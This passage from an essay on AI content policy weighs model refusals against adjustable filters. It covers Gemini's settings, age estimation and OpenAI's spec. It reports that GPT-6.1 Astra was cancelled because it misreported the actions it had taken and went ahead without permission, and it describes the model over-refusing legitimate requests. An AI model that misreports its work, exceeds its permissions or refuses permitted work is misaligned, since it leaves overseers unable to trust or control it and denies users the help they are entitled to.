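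OpenAI handled one such case by writing the tolerated risk into its policy. Under its spec, the model should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper but refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could misuse the first answer, and treats that as misuse by a person, for which it may act against the account. A reviewer applying this rule can pass the answer without calling it a minor violation. The weakness is that OpenAI has to detect the misuse, which is hard to do when a shoplifter asks only one polite question.

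A company can also hold back the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had regressed in two areas. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Pearl (2026) reported this in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI's decision was probably easier than Google's would have been, because hardly any user wants a model that misreports its own work. Many users did want 2.5 Flash to refuse less, and cancelling it would have left them with 2.0 Flash.

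### Leaving the choice to filters

Google could leave some of these decisions to its customers. The Gemini developer service has settings for how strictly it filters hate speech, sexually explicit material and other types of content. A publisher of crime fiction could loosen them, and a school could tighten them.

This arrangement works better with a permissive model than with a strict one, because a filter can only remove answers. If the model will write the mayor's speech, a school can block it and a publisher can allow it, but no filter setting will produce the speech if the model has learned to refuse. Refusals by the model itself may have caused the problem with the survivors' apps, since the developers reported refusals even with every filter off.

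Adjustable filters therefore give Google a reasonable justification for training for permissiveness, if the strict settings work and vulnerable users get them by default. Both conditions are hard to meet. Filters make mistakes, such as blocking a batch of 30 images because of one. Like the autorater, a filter for hateful language also has to distinguish a villain's speech from propaganda, and it has to do so instantly for every answer.

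The service also has to know how old the user is. OpenAI planned to use AI to estimate users' ages for adult mode, and its internal tests found an error rate of about 10%. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and misjudges one in ten people in each group. It would give 10,000 minors the adult settings and 90,000 adults the children's settings. Stricter identity checks would reduce both numbers, but people would have to hand over documents before asking a chatbot about subjects they may be embarrassed to discuss.

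Customers can also make bad choices. A developer who switches off a filter to help survivors of abuse has a good reason, while one who does it because refusals annoy paying users may not, and Google sees the same setting in both cases. Google could ask developers why they need the loosest settings and check how they use them. That would suit Darcy, who, if the forum post is his, had already met with Google staff. It would burden a lone novelist with an ordinary subscription, whose access to the mayor's speech would still depend on Google's defaults.
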